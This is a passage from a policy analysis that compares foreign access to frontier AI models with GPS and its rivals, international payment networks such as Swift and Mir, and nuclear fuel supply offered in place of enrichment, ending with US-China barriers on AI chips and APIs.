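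Plans for Galileo may also have improved the American service. An American official announced the end of selective availability at a conference in Edinburgh, two years after Europe decided to build Galileo. According to Inside GNSS, whose writer was there, the message was meant particularly for Europe. The official reason was to serve civil and commercial users better. Washington may also have hoped to make Galileo look unnecessary, but Europe still built it.

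### Time and money

| System | Decision | Service | Years taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou | January 1994 | China, end of 2000; Asia-Pacific, December 2012; worldwide, July 2020 | About 7, 19 and 26 | $9 billion to $10.6 billion by 2020, mostly as planned in 2013 |
| Galileo | 1998 | First worldwide services, December 2016 | About 18 | Around €10 billion by 2016 |
| NavIC | 2006 | India and up to 1,500 km around it, 2016 | About 10 | Initial budget of roughly $300 million |

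*China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2022) gives the dates for BeiDou's services. The cost is the sum of two figures that Wilson gives for different periods. Spread over 26 years, that total is about $350 million to $400 million a year, which a large state can afford.

Time was the greater burden. In *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*, Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski (2014) count 34 years from the 1986 approval to worldwide service, compared with 22 years for GPS in the United States. They found that China gained little or nothing in speed or performance from coming second.

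China tried to join Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, in 2003 but later pulled out to concentrate on its own system, BeiDou, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

A state that built its own system could still depend on foreign parts. A navigation satellite relies on its atomic clock, and an early BeiDou satellite that reportedly carried only Chinese clocks had trouble keeping time. Later BeiDou satellites carried both Chinese and Swiss clocks.

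India also bought foreign clocks, and several of them failed. The latest to fail stopped on 13 March 2026, three days after its satellite reached the end of its planned ten-year life. That left three working satellites, one fewer than a receiver needs. A replacement had been stranded in the wrong orbit since January 2025 because a command never reached a valve in its engine, according to The Space Review. Six of the 11 navigation satellites India has launched have failed wholly or partly.

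At the end of July the Indian government acknowledged that NavIC could not provide navigation on its own, as Business Today's *Only three satellites left active* (2026) reported. It had promised three more satellites by the end of the year, according to GPS World's *India's NavIC constellation in jeopardy as majority of satellites become defunct* (2025). The government also said that users faced no security or operational vulnerability. This is probably true for most users, since an ordinary phone can use GPS and other systems. It is harder to believe for the armed forces, because NavIC was supposed to give them a signal that no other country could switch off.

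### Why the substitutes didn't replace GPS

Free access to GPS slowed China's development of BeiDou. Pollpeter and colleagues report that some leaders saw no need to spend scarce money replacing a service China already got for free. A lack of money and the higher priority of human spaceflight also delayed BeiDou, so nobody can say how many of the 34 years were due to GPS.

Access to GPS also kept people in China using it long after the country had its own satellites. In 2010, a decade after BeiDou's first service, GPS still had 95% of the Chinese receiver market. BeiDou receivers cost several times as much as GPS receivers and worked less well. Chinese power stations, banks and internet systems relied on GPS. Even Chinese border patrols, which carried BeiDou equipment, appeared to use GPS when they needed a more precise position.

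The army's need for an independent signal kept the programme alive through those years. Commercial motives became important after 2000, when the United States improved its civilian service by ending selective availability. This made satellite navigation much more useful to ordinary people, and China saw an industry worth having.

When the new systems arrived, manufacturers added them to their receivers and kept GPS. By 2015 almost 60% of available receivers, chips and modules could use at least two systems, and all of those devices supported GPS, according to figures Wilson quotes. Extra satellites improve accuracy among tall buildings, which block part of the sky, and supporting another system needs little extra hardware. Governments helped by publishing the technical details of their signals.

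A threat to cut off GPS is now weaker because a phone that already receives GPS, Galileo and BeiDou signals has a tested fallback. It would switch automatically and lose little accuracy. The United States still provides the most widely used signal, but little of the chokepoint effect remains.

### How frontier AI differs

GPS satellites broadcast their signal and receive nothing back from users, so the US government can't tell from the signal who is using it, where they are or what they are doing. China and India therefore had to worry about being cut off but not about being watched. A government that sent its requests to a foreign AI model would have to worry about both, which gives it more reason to want its own.

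The first version of BeiDou was closer to an API. Users had to transmit as well as receive, and a ground station helped find their position. Beijing Review presented this as an advantage, since the boss of a taxi company could see where all the taxis were. But the design could handle only 800,000 users, and whoever ran it could have tracked them. China's later systems provide navigation with a one-way signal, like GPS.

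An AI provider can also close one ministry's accounts without affecting other users, whereas selective availability degraded the GPS signal for American civilians as much as for the Chinese army.

The comparison is also misleading about how access affects efforts to build a substitute. A GPS signal contains little more than times and orbits, and someone who received it for 20 years would learn nothing about making an atomic clock, whereas a model's answers can be used to train another model. Access to GPS delayed BeiDou by weakening the case for funding it. Access to frontier AI could also weaken the case for funding a substitute, but it would make the substitute cheaper to build, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

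A receiver can combine signals from several countries' satellites because they all supply the same kind of measurement, and it can calculate how well those measurements agree. A ministry can keep several AI models available, but it can't combine their advice as easily and has to check each one's work separately.

A somewhat less accurate system was also good enough for most navigation. In 2014 BeiDou was accurate to about 10 metres and the newest GPS satellites to about 3, but a fishing boat could manage with either. In cyber defence, an older AI model would be a poorer substitute for a frontier model than BeiDou was for GPS in navigation.

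An additional GPS user costs the United States nothing, so it could offer the service to the whole world without limits. But each request to an AI model uses computing power, and a provider short of chips would have to charge for access or ration it. Chinese supporters of a domestic AI system would then have an easier case to make than BeiDou's supporters, who had to argue against a free and unlimited service.

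They would also start from a much stronger position than BeiDou's supporters, who had to persuade their government to begin from nothing. Chinese companies already make models about half a year behind the best American ones.

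## Why states built their own payment networks

A payment needs a bank at each end, whereas a satellite navigation receiver works even if nobody else uses the same satellites. A state that wants to stop relying on a foreign payment network therefore has to build a substitute and persuade others to join it. Russia did both at home but has struggled to find partners abroad.

### Messages and card payments

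Most banks that send money abroad use Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium. Swift has over 11,500 members and describes itself as a secure messaging system that doesn't move money. Suppose a Turkish importer owes an Indian supplier $100,000. The importer's bank keeps a dollar account at a third bank, called a correspondent, and uses Swift to send it a payment instruction. The correspondent takes $100,000 out of that account and credits the supplier's bank. If the Turkish bank lost access to Swift, it would still own the dollars, but it would have no standard way to tell the correspondent where to send them.

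Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard do more of the work. A purchase goes through these steps:

1. The shop's terminal sends the card number and the amount to the shop's bank, which passes them to the network.
2. The network works out which bank issued the card and asks it to approve the payment. This is authorization, and it takes a second or two.
3. Later, the network adds up what the banks owe each other, which is called clearing. If Bank A's customers spent 100 at shops that use Bank B, and Bank B's customers spent 70 at shops that use Bank A, then Bank A owes 30.
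4. Bank A pays the 30, often through accounts at the central bank.

A foreign network can therefore stop a payment between two banks in the same city if its computers handle the second step.

### Reading the messages

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain Swift's data. Treasury Secretary John Snow said the first subpoenas were narrow. Privacy International's *Pulling a Swift one?* reports that Swift said it could not search for individual records and offered all of them. The records held the names, addresses and account numbers of senders and receivers. Investigators could previously get records on particular accounts if they showed cause, but this programme gave them far more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data*. The public learned of the programme in June 2006.

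The Treasury could reach so much data because Swift backed up every transaction at each of its data centres, one of which was in the United States. Swift then handled roughly 11 million transactions a day, and a subpoena to the US centre covered payments in more than 200 countries, as the legal news site Out-Law explained.

Swift later opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped copying messages within Europe to its American centre. But an agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since August 2010, lets the Treasury keep requesting European data, and the EU's police agency checks each request. European users gained this partial protection almost nine years after the attacks. An agreement on AI access would also have to cover backup copies of users' requests to the model, since a single copy in the wrong country could expose them all.

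### Iran loses access twice

In March 2012 the EU ordered Swift to stop serving Iranian banks under European sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. Swift cut off about 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). Swift's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". American lawmakers had been pressing for the cutoff and in January had proposed sanctions aimed at Swift and its board, whose chairman came from Citigroup and deputy chairman from the Swiss bank UBS, as Treasury & Risk (2012) reported.

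Iran then accepted limits on its nuclear work in the 2015 agreement. The EU lifted the messaging restrictions in January 2016, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had verified Iran's first steps to comply. Up to this point, the case supports the idea that a state will accept restraint partly to regain access.

In May 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, although the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. American sanctions returned in November, and Swift suspended several Iranian banks. The EU had forbidden European companies to comply with the sanctions, but Swift and the banks that own it could not risk losing the American market. Because Iran lost access while it was complying, any later promise of access is less credible. The episode also gives reason to doubt that a company in a third country could run an AI service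 neutrally.

### Bringing Russian card payments home

Russia had its first warning in March 2014, when Visa and Mastercard stopped serving four Russian banks because of American sanctions that followed its annexation of Crimea. Bank Rossiya, used by close associates of President Putin, said the companies had acted "without warning", according to Daily Sabah's *Visa, Mastercard block transactions* (2014). Service at one of the four, SMP Bank, soon resumed. Russia had been planning its own card system for years, but the suspension made the plan more urgent, Euromoney reported at the time.

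That spring Putin signed a law that barred foreign card companies from cutting off Russian clients on their own initiative. It also required them to process Russian payments inside the country and leave large security deposits with the central bank, according to The Moscow Times. The central bank set up a company, NSPK, to do the processing. According to BOFIT (2015), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, Visa and Mastercard complied because they handled 95% of Russian card payments and, if they had kept their processing abroad, would have owed deposits large enough to make their Russian business unprofitable. By May 2015, little more than a year after the suspension, both were moving their processing to NSPK.

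NSPK announced the first of its own Mir cards in December 2015. The state could supply Mir with users because pensioners, public employees and people on benefits get their money on Mir cards. Even so, Mir had only 25.7% of the market in the last quarter of 2021, according to Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026).

Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Mastercard (2022) announced that Russian cards would stop working on its network inside and outside the country. A day later it added that domestic payments ran over a switch controlled by the central bank and that Mastercard could not block them. Russians went on using the same cards in shops at home because the country had already moved domestic processing to its own switch, even for American-branded cards. Mir alone couldn't have achieved this, since most of the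 market still used other brands.

These cards still work in Russian shops in 2026, but their share has fallen below 17%. NSPK pays to support them and wants to phase them out. It plans to cut the fee issuing banks earn on each payment to 1% in 2027 and zero in 2028, according to www1.ru (2026). Mir cards accounted for two-thirds of card transactions in 2024, worth 105.9 trillion rubles, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2024* (2025).

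### Why Mir shrank abroad

Visa and Mastercard cards issued by Russian banks did not work outside Russia. In March 2022 the central bank advised travellers to take cash, or Mir cards if they were going to one of nine places that accepted them, including Turkey, Vietnam and Kazakhstan.

Washington then pressured the foreign banks by sanctioning NSPK's head and warning banks against helping Russia through Mir. In September 2022 all five Turkish banks that handled the cards stopped doing so, as did Uzbekistan's processing centre, according to American Banker's *U.S. sanctions threat zaps Russia's homegrown Mir cards in setback*. A deputy governor of Uzbekistan's central bank said it was hard to tell whether a card's user was under sanctions. NSPK stopped publishing a list of countries that accepted Mir. In February 2024 the United States sanctioned NSPK itself. Kyrgyzstan's central bank still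 lists Mir as an authorised system, but the cards have not worked there for over two years, according to Akchabar's *'Mir' cards are still valid in Kyrgyzstan* (2026).

Russian banks have partly worked around the problem. Customers of some banks can pay abroad by scanning a QR code with their banking app, and in 2026 Sberbank extended this to Argentina and Brazil, according to www1.ru's *QR instead of plastic* (2026). The central bank's development programme for 2026–2028 calls for infrastructure that is "independent (but not isolated from the outside world)". Russia has largely achieved independence in card payments, but avoiding isolation also depends on banks in other countries, which have their own American business to protect.

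SPFS, the Russian central bank's substitute for Swift, has the same difficulty. Russia created it in response to the sanctions of 2014. It can carry messages in Swift's formats, so technology is a small part of the problem. According to Bank of Russia guidance, SPFS is useful only to banks that already have correspondent accounts with each other. By April 2025 it had 177 foreign participants from 24 countries, according to Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025). The US Treasury warned in November 2024 that it could treat joining SPFS as a red flag, which gives any bank with American customers a good reason to stay out.

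SPFS had 557 participants in January 2024, nearly 5% as many as Swift's 11,500. The SPFS participants could form about 155,000 pairs, or about 0.2% of the roughly 66 million possible on Swift. Most pairs of banks never need to deal with each other, so the real gap is smaller, but a bank choosing where to connect would still find far fewer partners on SPFS.

*Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, reports that Swift has disconnected 93 Russian institutions since 2022. It says Russian users sent 18 million Swift messages in 2024, and its figures imply about 157 million in 2021. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in showing that sanctions work. The drop overstates the harm to Russian trade, because much of it was in domestic messages that no longer needed Swift.

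### What China and India built

China and India have larger home markets than Russia, and neither waited for a cut-off as broad as Russia's.

| System | Started | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnionPay (China) | 2002 | Card network | Usable in 180 countries and regions in 2022 |
| CIPS (China) | 2015 | Clears and settles payments in yuan between banks | About 175 trillion yuan in 2024 |
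| RuPay (India) | 2012 | Card network | Over 600 million cards by late 2020 |
| Mir (Russia) | 2015 | Card network | 493.9 million cards issued by April 2026 |
| SPFS (Russia) | After the 2014 sanctions | Carries messages between banks | 177 foreign participants in April 2025 |

For years China protected UnionPay by keeping foreign networks from processing domestic card payments in yuan. Mastercard's joint venture began processing them only in 2024. India mainly wanted to lower fees and widen access to banking, and it promoted RuPay by giving its cards to people who opened free basic bank accounts under a government scheme. UPI, a phone payment system from RuPay's operator, handled about 20 billion payments a month in late 2025.

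CIPS does more than SPFS because it settles payments as well as carrying messages. In 2024 it handled about 8.2 million payments, averaging about 21 million yuan ($3 million) each. Many foreign banks still send their instructions for these payments over Swift, the messaging network that connects most of the world's banks. CIPS therefore lets China settle yuan payments through a system that American banks don't control, but it has not replaced Swift.

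Chinese systems could not easily replace Western ones for Russia. Sberbank considered issuing cards that used both Mir and UnionPay. But Lipis, a payments expert, told Fortune (2022) that neither Mir nor the Chinese systems were adequate substitutes abroad, and that UnionPay could face American sanctions if it knowingly helped Russian banks evade them.

### Europe's channel with almost no users

In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to keep some trade with Iran going after the United States restored its sanctions. Suppose a German firm sells €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian firm buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian exporter. The Italian firm pays the German one, and the hospital pays the exporter through a partner company in Iran. Both sellers get their money without any payment between Europe and Iran that American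 sanctions could block.

INSTEX completed one transaction, an export of medical goods in March 2020. By then six more European states had joined or announced that they would. The ten states that owned it in 2023 closed it that year and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iranian officials said Europe had done too little.

INSTEX was held back by a lack of trade, not by its bookkeeping. It needed European buyers of Iranian goods to balance the sellers, but Iran's main export was oil, which INSTEX didn't handle. Large European companies also had more to lose in the United States than to gain in Iran. The founding governments could set up the company, but they couldn't make anyone trade through it. Iran's reluctance also contributed, so INSTEX doesn't clearly show how a substitute fares when both sides are willing to use it.

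Europe's current projects start with more users. Visa and Mastercard handle about two-thirds of card payments in the euro area. In 2024, a group of European banks launched Wero, a phone payment system. It gained millions of users quickly, partly because French banks moved customers of an existing service onto it. The European Central Bank also plans a digital euro, which would be central bank money for everyday payments. As of October 2025, the bank aimed to start a pilot in 2027 and launch the currency in 2029 if lawmakers passed the necessary law in 2026.

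### A model needs no partners, but it must keep up

A national AI model avoids the problem that held back Mir, SPFS and INSTEX, because it works just as well if no other country uses it. Washington could not weaken such a model by warning foreign banks or companies to stay away, as it did with Mir, though it could still restrict the chips. Having more users does help indirectly, because their payments fund the next model and programmers write more tools for a popular one, but China's home market is large enough to provide much of that without foreign partners.

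Keeping an AI model current is much harder than keeping a payment network current. Approving a card payment in 2026 takes roughly the same checks as in 2015, so a network that copies established technology can run for decades with ordinary maintenance. People in Moscow can still buy groceries with a Visa card from 2021, but an AI model from that year would be useless for most of what governments now want from one. If a state started with a model six months behind the frontier and then stopped developing or downloading new ones, it would be four and a half years behind after four years. To keep up, it would have to keep paying for new models, whereas Russia could build its card switch once and then maintain it.

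Russia got its fastest protection by making foreign companies move their processing into the country, and a recipient of AI access might similarly ask that the model run on its soil. Visa and Mastercard gave up little by agreeing, since the rules for routing a payment aren't very secret, but an AI provider would have to put the weights within the recipient's reach. Russia also had bargaining power because both companies wanted to keep their Russian business, but China can't threaten to expel Anthropic, which doesn't sell its models there.

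The 2014 suspension affected only four banks, but it hastened the law that left Visa and Mastercard unable to stop everyday card payments across Russia in 2022. A provider that cuts off AI access over a small dispute could likewise lose leverage it would want in a large one. It would probably lose that leverage more slowly than the card companies did, because a government can order companies to move card processing to a domestic network within a year but can't obtain a frontier model by passing a law.

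## Nuclear fuel supplied in place of enrichment technology

Suppliers of nuclear fuel have often offered countries ready-made fuel for their power stations and wanted them to promise to do without enrichment technology, because it can also make material for bombs. An offer of AI access without the weights would follow the same pattern. The United States, by contrast, let other countries use GPS without making them promise not to build satellites.

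### What the treaty promises

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3% to 5% for a typical power reactor, and the same equipment can raise it to about 90%, which is suitable for a bomb.

Raising the share of uranium-235 to 5% takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%, so a country that enriches uranium only for its power stations has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. A country can also extract plutonium for a weapon from used fuel, through a chemical process called reprocessing.

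The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members give up nuclear weapons, and in exchange the five promise to share civilian nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. The treaty calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right", but *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) notes that Washington has neither denied nor acknowledged that this right covers making fuel. A supplier that wants a member to give up enrichment is asking for more than the treaty plainly requires.

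### Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, India, for their expected thirty-year life. India promised to use no other fuel there, to accept inspections and not to reprocess the used fuel without American consent.

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. But in 1978 the US Congress passed a law barring nuclear exports, after a grace period, to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and India refused to do so. Fuel had already begun to arrive late. According to a statement to the Parliament of India (1978), a 7.6-tonne consignment due in September 1977 was held up while Congress considered the bill.

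In June 1980 President Carter approved two more shipments of nuclear fuel to India. His deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, defended them at a hearing recorded in the US Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). Christopher said India had met its obligations under the 1963 agreement. He argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would probably consider itself free of those obligations and might reprocess the used fuel. Henry Rowen of Stanford University testified at the same hearing that the used fuel contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and he called India's position "blackmail". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the used fuel held enough plutonium for about 125 bombs, though India would first have had to extract it.

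The House voted to block the fuel shipments to India's Tarapur reactors, but the Senate let them through by two votes. American exports then stopped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. France took over as supplier, and China and Russia later supplied the reactors too. The cut-off did not make India accept full inspections, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons. The United States had used up its leverage at Tarapur and gained very little, because India could buy equivalent fuel elsewhere.

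When the United States and India agreed to resume nuclear trade in 2008, India wanted protection against another cut-off. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to bring together other friendly suppliers. An Indian official said the reserve could last for the lifetime of the reactors. But President Bush told Congress that these promises were political and not legally binding, and the State Department said they did not cover a cut-off that India had brought on itself, for example by testing another weapon. Either country could also end the agreement with a year's notice.

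### A tenth of a French enrichment plant

To secure a supply of enriched uranium, the Shah of Iran lent France $1 billion in 1974 to build Eurodif, an enrichment plant that would also serve Belgium, Italy and Spain. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. France ran the plant and kept the technology to itself, so its partners would get enriched uranium without learning how to produce it.

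After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled the contract because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power. A long legal dispute followed over the loan and the cancelled orders. By 1991 Iran had changed its mind. Its foreign minister asked for enriched uranium just as the two sides were about to settle, according to French newspaper reports relayed in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France refused, saying that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest, but never received any fuel.

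Iran also kept its indirect 10% stake in the Eurodif plant, which it held through its atomic energy organisation's 40% share of a company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that this stake gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take any uranium. At the time, France was withholding even the dividends because of UN sanctions.

Iran cites Eurodif as proof that it can't rely on foreign suppliers. That account leaves out Iran's own cancellation of the deal, but the country's stake in Eurodif did fail to guarantee supply. The UAE's investments in American data centres could likewise fail to guarantee access to American models.

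Iranian reluctance to depend on others also predates the revolution. In the mid-1970s, the United States suggested that any plant in Iran for reprocessing American fuel should belong to several countries. According to Cleary, the American ambassador reported that Iranians resented this as a device to impose international control. The Shah was an American ally, but his negotiators rejected the proposal.

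### Bushehr

Russia built a reactor at Bushehr, on Iran's coast, and supplied its fuel. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia was to take the fuel back after use so that Iran could not extract the plutonium. The United States had opposed the project for years but dropped its objections after this agreement, according to Arms Control Today's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*.

The first fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor arrived in December 2007, months late. Russia attributed the delay to unpaid Iranian bills, while Iran said it was due to Western pressure on Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran receives final shipment of fuel for Bushehr*. By late January 2008, Iran had all 82 tonnes needed to start the reactor. Russia's foreign ministry said the delivery made Iranian enrichment unnecessary, according to Iran Watch's *Russia Supplies Fuel for Iran's Bushehr Reactor* (2007).

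Iran kept enriching uranium. By January 2014 it had made enough low-enriched uranium for as many as eight bombs if enriched further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Iran could not blame sanctions for a lack of reactor fuel, because the UN resolutions specifically allowed it to import the fuel, as Perkovich and Goldschmidt (2009) pointed out.

Iran still wanted to enrich uranium after Russia supplied fuel for Bushehr, but this is a poor test of a trade because Russia did not require Iran to stop enriching. The United States proposed such a trade in early 2026. Its envoy, Steve Witkoff, said American negotiators had offered to pay for Iran's fuel in return for ten years without enrichment, and that Iran "flatly rejected" the offer, according to Sputnik's *US Allegedly Offered Fuel Swap For Iranian Halt On Uranium Enrichment* (2026). The Russian news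 site Mail.ru, citing the New York Times, described the offer as a permanent supply of free fuel. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was still offering Iran free nuclear fuel in September, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az (2026). In August he had said that Iran's nuclear programme never had anything to do with commercial enrichment (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026). If he is right, free fuel would not give Iran what it wanted from enrichment. Monitored access has the same weakness when a state wants model weights for military or intelligence use.

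### Why the UAE agreed

The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. American specialists call such a promise the "Gold Standard", and the UAE's agreement was the first to meet it, according to the introduction to Cleary's chapter. South Korea then built four reactors at Barakah, which now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The UAE gave up less by promising not to enrich uranium than Iran would have. It had no enrichment plant to close, and a country with four reactors can buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it. The UAE can also ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country better terms.

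The UAE's relations with Washington probably mattered more. Cleary studied American efforts to stop Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making nuclear fuel, and concludes that leaders are most likely to give up fuel-making when they consider their relationship with the United States vital and believe that making fuel would endanger it. That describes the UAE well but not China, which would have to find the AI service itself worth the restraint.

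### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

States that want their own enrichment often argue that suppliers could cut them off for political reasons. The IAEA set up a fuel bank to answer that argument. The bank stores 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, a compound, containing about 61 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. A large reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of uranium a year, so the bank could keep one running for about three years. Donors, including the United States, the EU and the UAE, gave $150 million to set the bank up and run it for at least ten years, according to the IAEA.

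A state can buy from the bank only if it meets several conditions:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply;
- it can't get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- it has an agreement in force that opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection;
- it is in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The last two conditions come from World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. They would have excluded India in 1980 because it had neither signed the treaty nor accepted full inspections. The bank protects a state that loses its supply because of a dispute it has no part in, but not one whose suppliers accuse it of breaking the rules.

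The plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that nobody had asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened in December 2019. The bank may discourage suppliers from cutting countries off for political reasons, but a simpler explanation is that countries can buy the fuel they need on the market. Cleary argued before the bank existed that most countries could already do so without difficulty, so guarantees of supply offered them little.

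The bank isn't fully independent of the big suppliers either. Of its 60 cylinders, 28 hold uranium enriched in Russia, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019). The IAEA also needed an agreement with Russia to ship the material through Russian territory.

### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

Scholars disagree about whether civilian nuclear help restrains weapons programmes or advances them. Stafford and Trager, who use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their case study of trading technology for restraint, think this help was an important factor in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine not to develop or keep nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, and only nine have done so. But American promises to defend allies also kept the number down, and the count alone doesn't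 show how much each contributed.

Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1945 and 2000 for his 2009 article *Spreading Temptation*. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Civilian projects train engineers and supply equipment, which makes a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to work.

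Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, published the same year, examined a narrower kind of help: weapon designs, bomb material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. It found that states that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

Critics of Fuhrmann's conclusion point out that a government already considering a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, so the help may not be what leads it to pursue one. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that such programmes attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

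These studies favour selling fuel rather than enrichment plants, because a buyer learns very little about enrichment from the fuel. Model access falls between the two, because a recipient could use the model's outputs to train its own model (distillation). Miller's argument about sanctions would apply to AI only if the recipient came to depend on the service.

### What a recipient can store

A country can store fuel for years, and a reactor usually runs for at least a year on the fuel already inside it. Russia withdrew most of its staff from Bushehr during the 2026 war. Only 20 remained in May, but the reactor was running at full capacity, according to *Russia’s Rosatom says construction of 2nd power unit at Iran’s Bushehr plant* (Eruygur, 2026). By contrast, a ministry that lost its connection to a foreign AI model would have to stop using it at once, even if it had paid for a year's tokens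 in advance, though it would still have the model's earlier answers.

To store the service itself, the recipient would need the weights, which, unlike fuel, never run out.

Inspectors can also check the number of fuel rods against the delivery records, and Russia can take the used rods home. An AI provider can count the tokens it supplies, but that count doesn't show what the recipient does with the answers, and the provider can't take them back.

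India gained some leverage over Washington as used fuel piled up at Tarapur, because the Americans feared what India might do with the plutonium in it. With AI access, the provider would accumulate records of the recipient's use unless the agreement prevented it, and each year the recipient would have more to fear from a dispute.

Uranium that went into the fuel bank in 2019 will still work in a reactor decades from now. An AI counterpart would need new models every few months, and they would have to come from the same few developers whose refusal to provide access it was meant to insure against.

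## How China has responded to American technology it cannot control

The US has never publicly offered China access to its frontier models, so the closest evidence of how China would respond comes from AI chips. Since the summer of 2025, the US government has let Nvidia sell China some of its older or weaker chips, but the Chinese government has kept most of them out even though Chinese companies wanted them.

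### Barriers on both sides

OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024, and Anthropic does not sell there either. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese bank, for example, can't open an account.

Even if the American side lifted these bans, Chinese law would restrict some uses. Since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, and the service's answers must comply with Chinese censorship rules. An American tutoring service for Chinese schools would need either a censored model or an exemption. The rules don't apply to organisations that use AI internally, so an arrangement limited to banks and ministries would avoid them.

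Chinese companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. The regulator defines such data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A power company's source code might well qualify. If it does, the companies with the most to gain from an American code-scanning service would need Beijing's permission to use it.

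### Demand despite the bans

Many people in China buy access to American models from unauthorised resellers. CNAS found that the top reseller of access to Claude's API had completed over 50,000 transactions. The resellers' customers include developers and researchers, and some use the models for ordinary work such as coding, translation and drafting. One reseller claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, though it has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

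The 50,000 transactions are only a rough measure of demand. One customer may have made hundreds of them, the count doesn't show how much each bought, and some resold access goes to laboratories that copy the models. But these buyers are paying for a service that could disappear any day, and they would have little chance of suing the seller. A lawful service would be more reliable and would probably attract more buyers, except those who would rather not show identification.

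Alibaba banned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, from 10 July 2026, even though its engineers used the tool and liked it. The ban came after a developer found code in the tool that was meant to detect whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat copying and would remove it, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Weeks before the ban, Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of copying its models, so the ban may have been partly retaliation.

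### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to be weak enough to sell to China under American export rules. The US government blocked those sales in April 2025 anyway, then allowed them again in July. At the end of that month, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had "backdoors" that would let someone track it or switch it off. The suspicion had some basis, because some American lawmakers had proposed making advanced chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips, especially for government work.

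Beijing may have been sincere in its complaint about the H20, or it may have used the complaint to win customers for Chinese chipmakers. The complaint would apply more strongly to a model served from abroad, because the provider of an API can, by design, monitor its users and cut them off. Nobody has shown that an H20 can be used to monitor its owner or be shut down remotely.

Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and each chip had to pass independent testing in the United States (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

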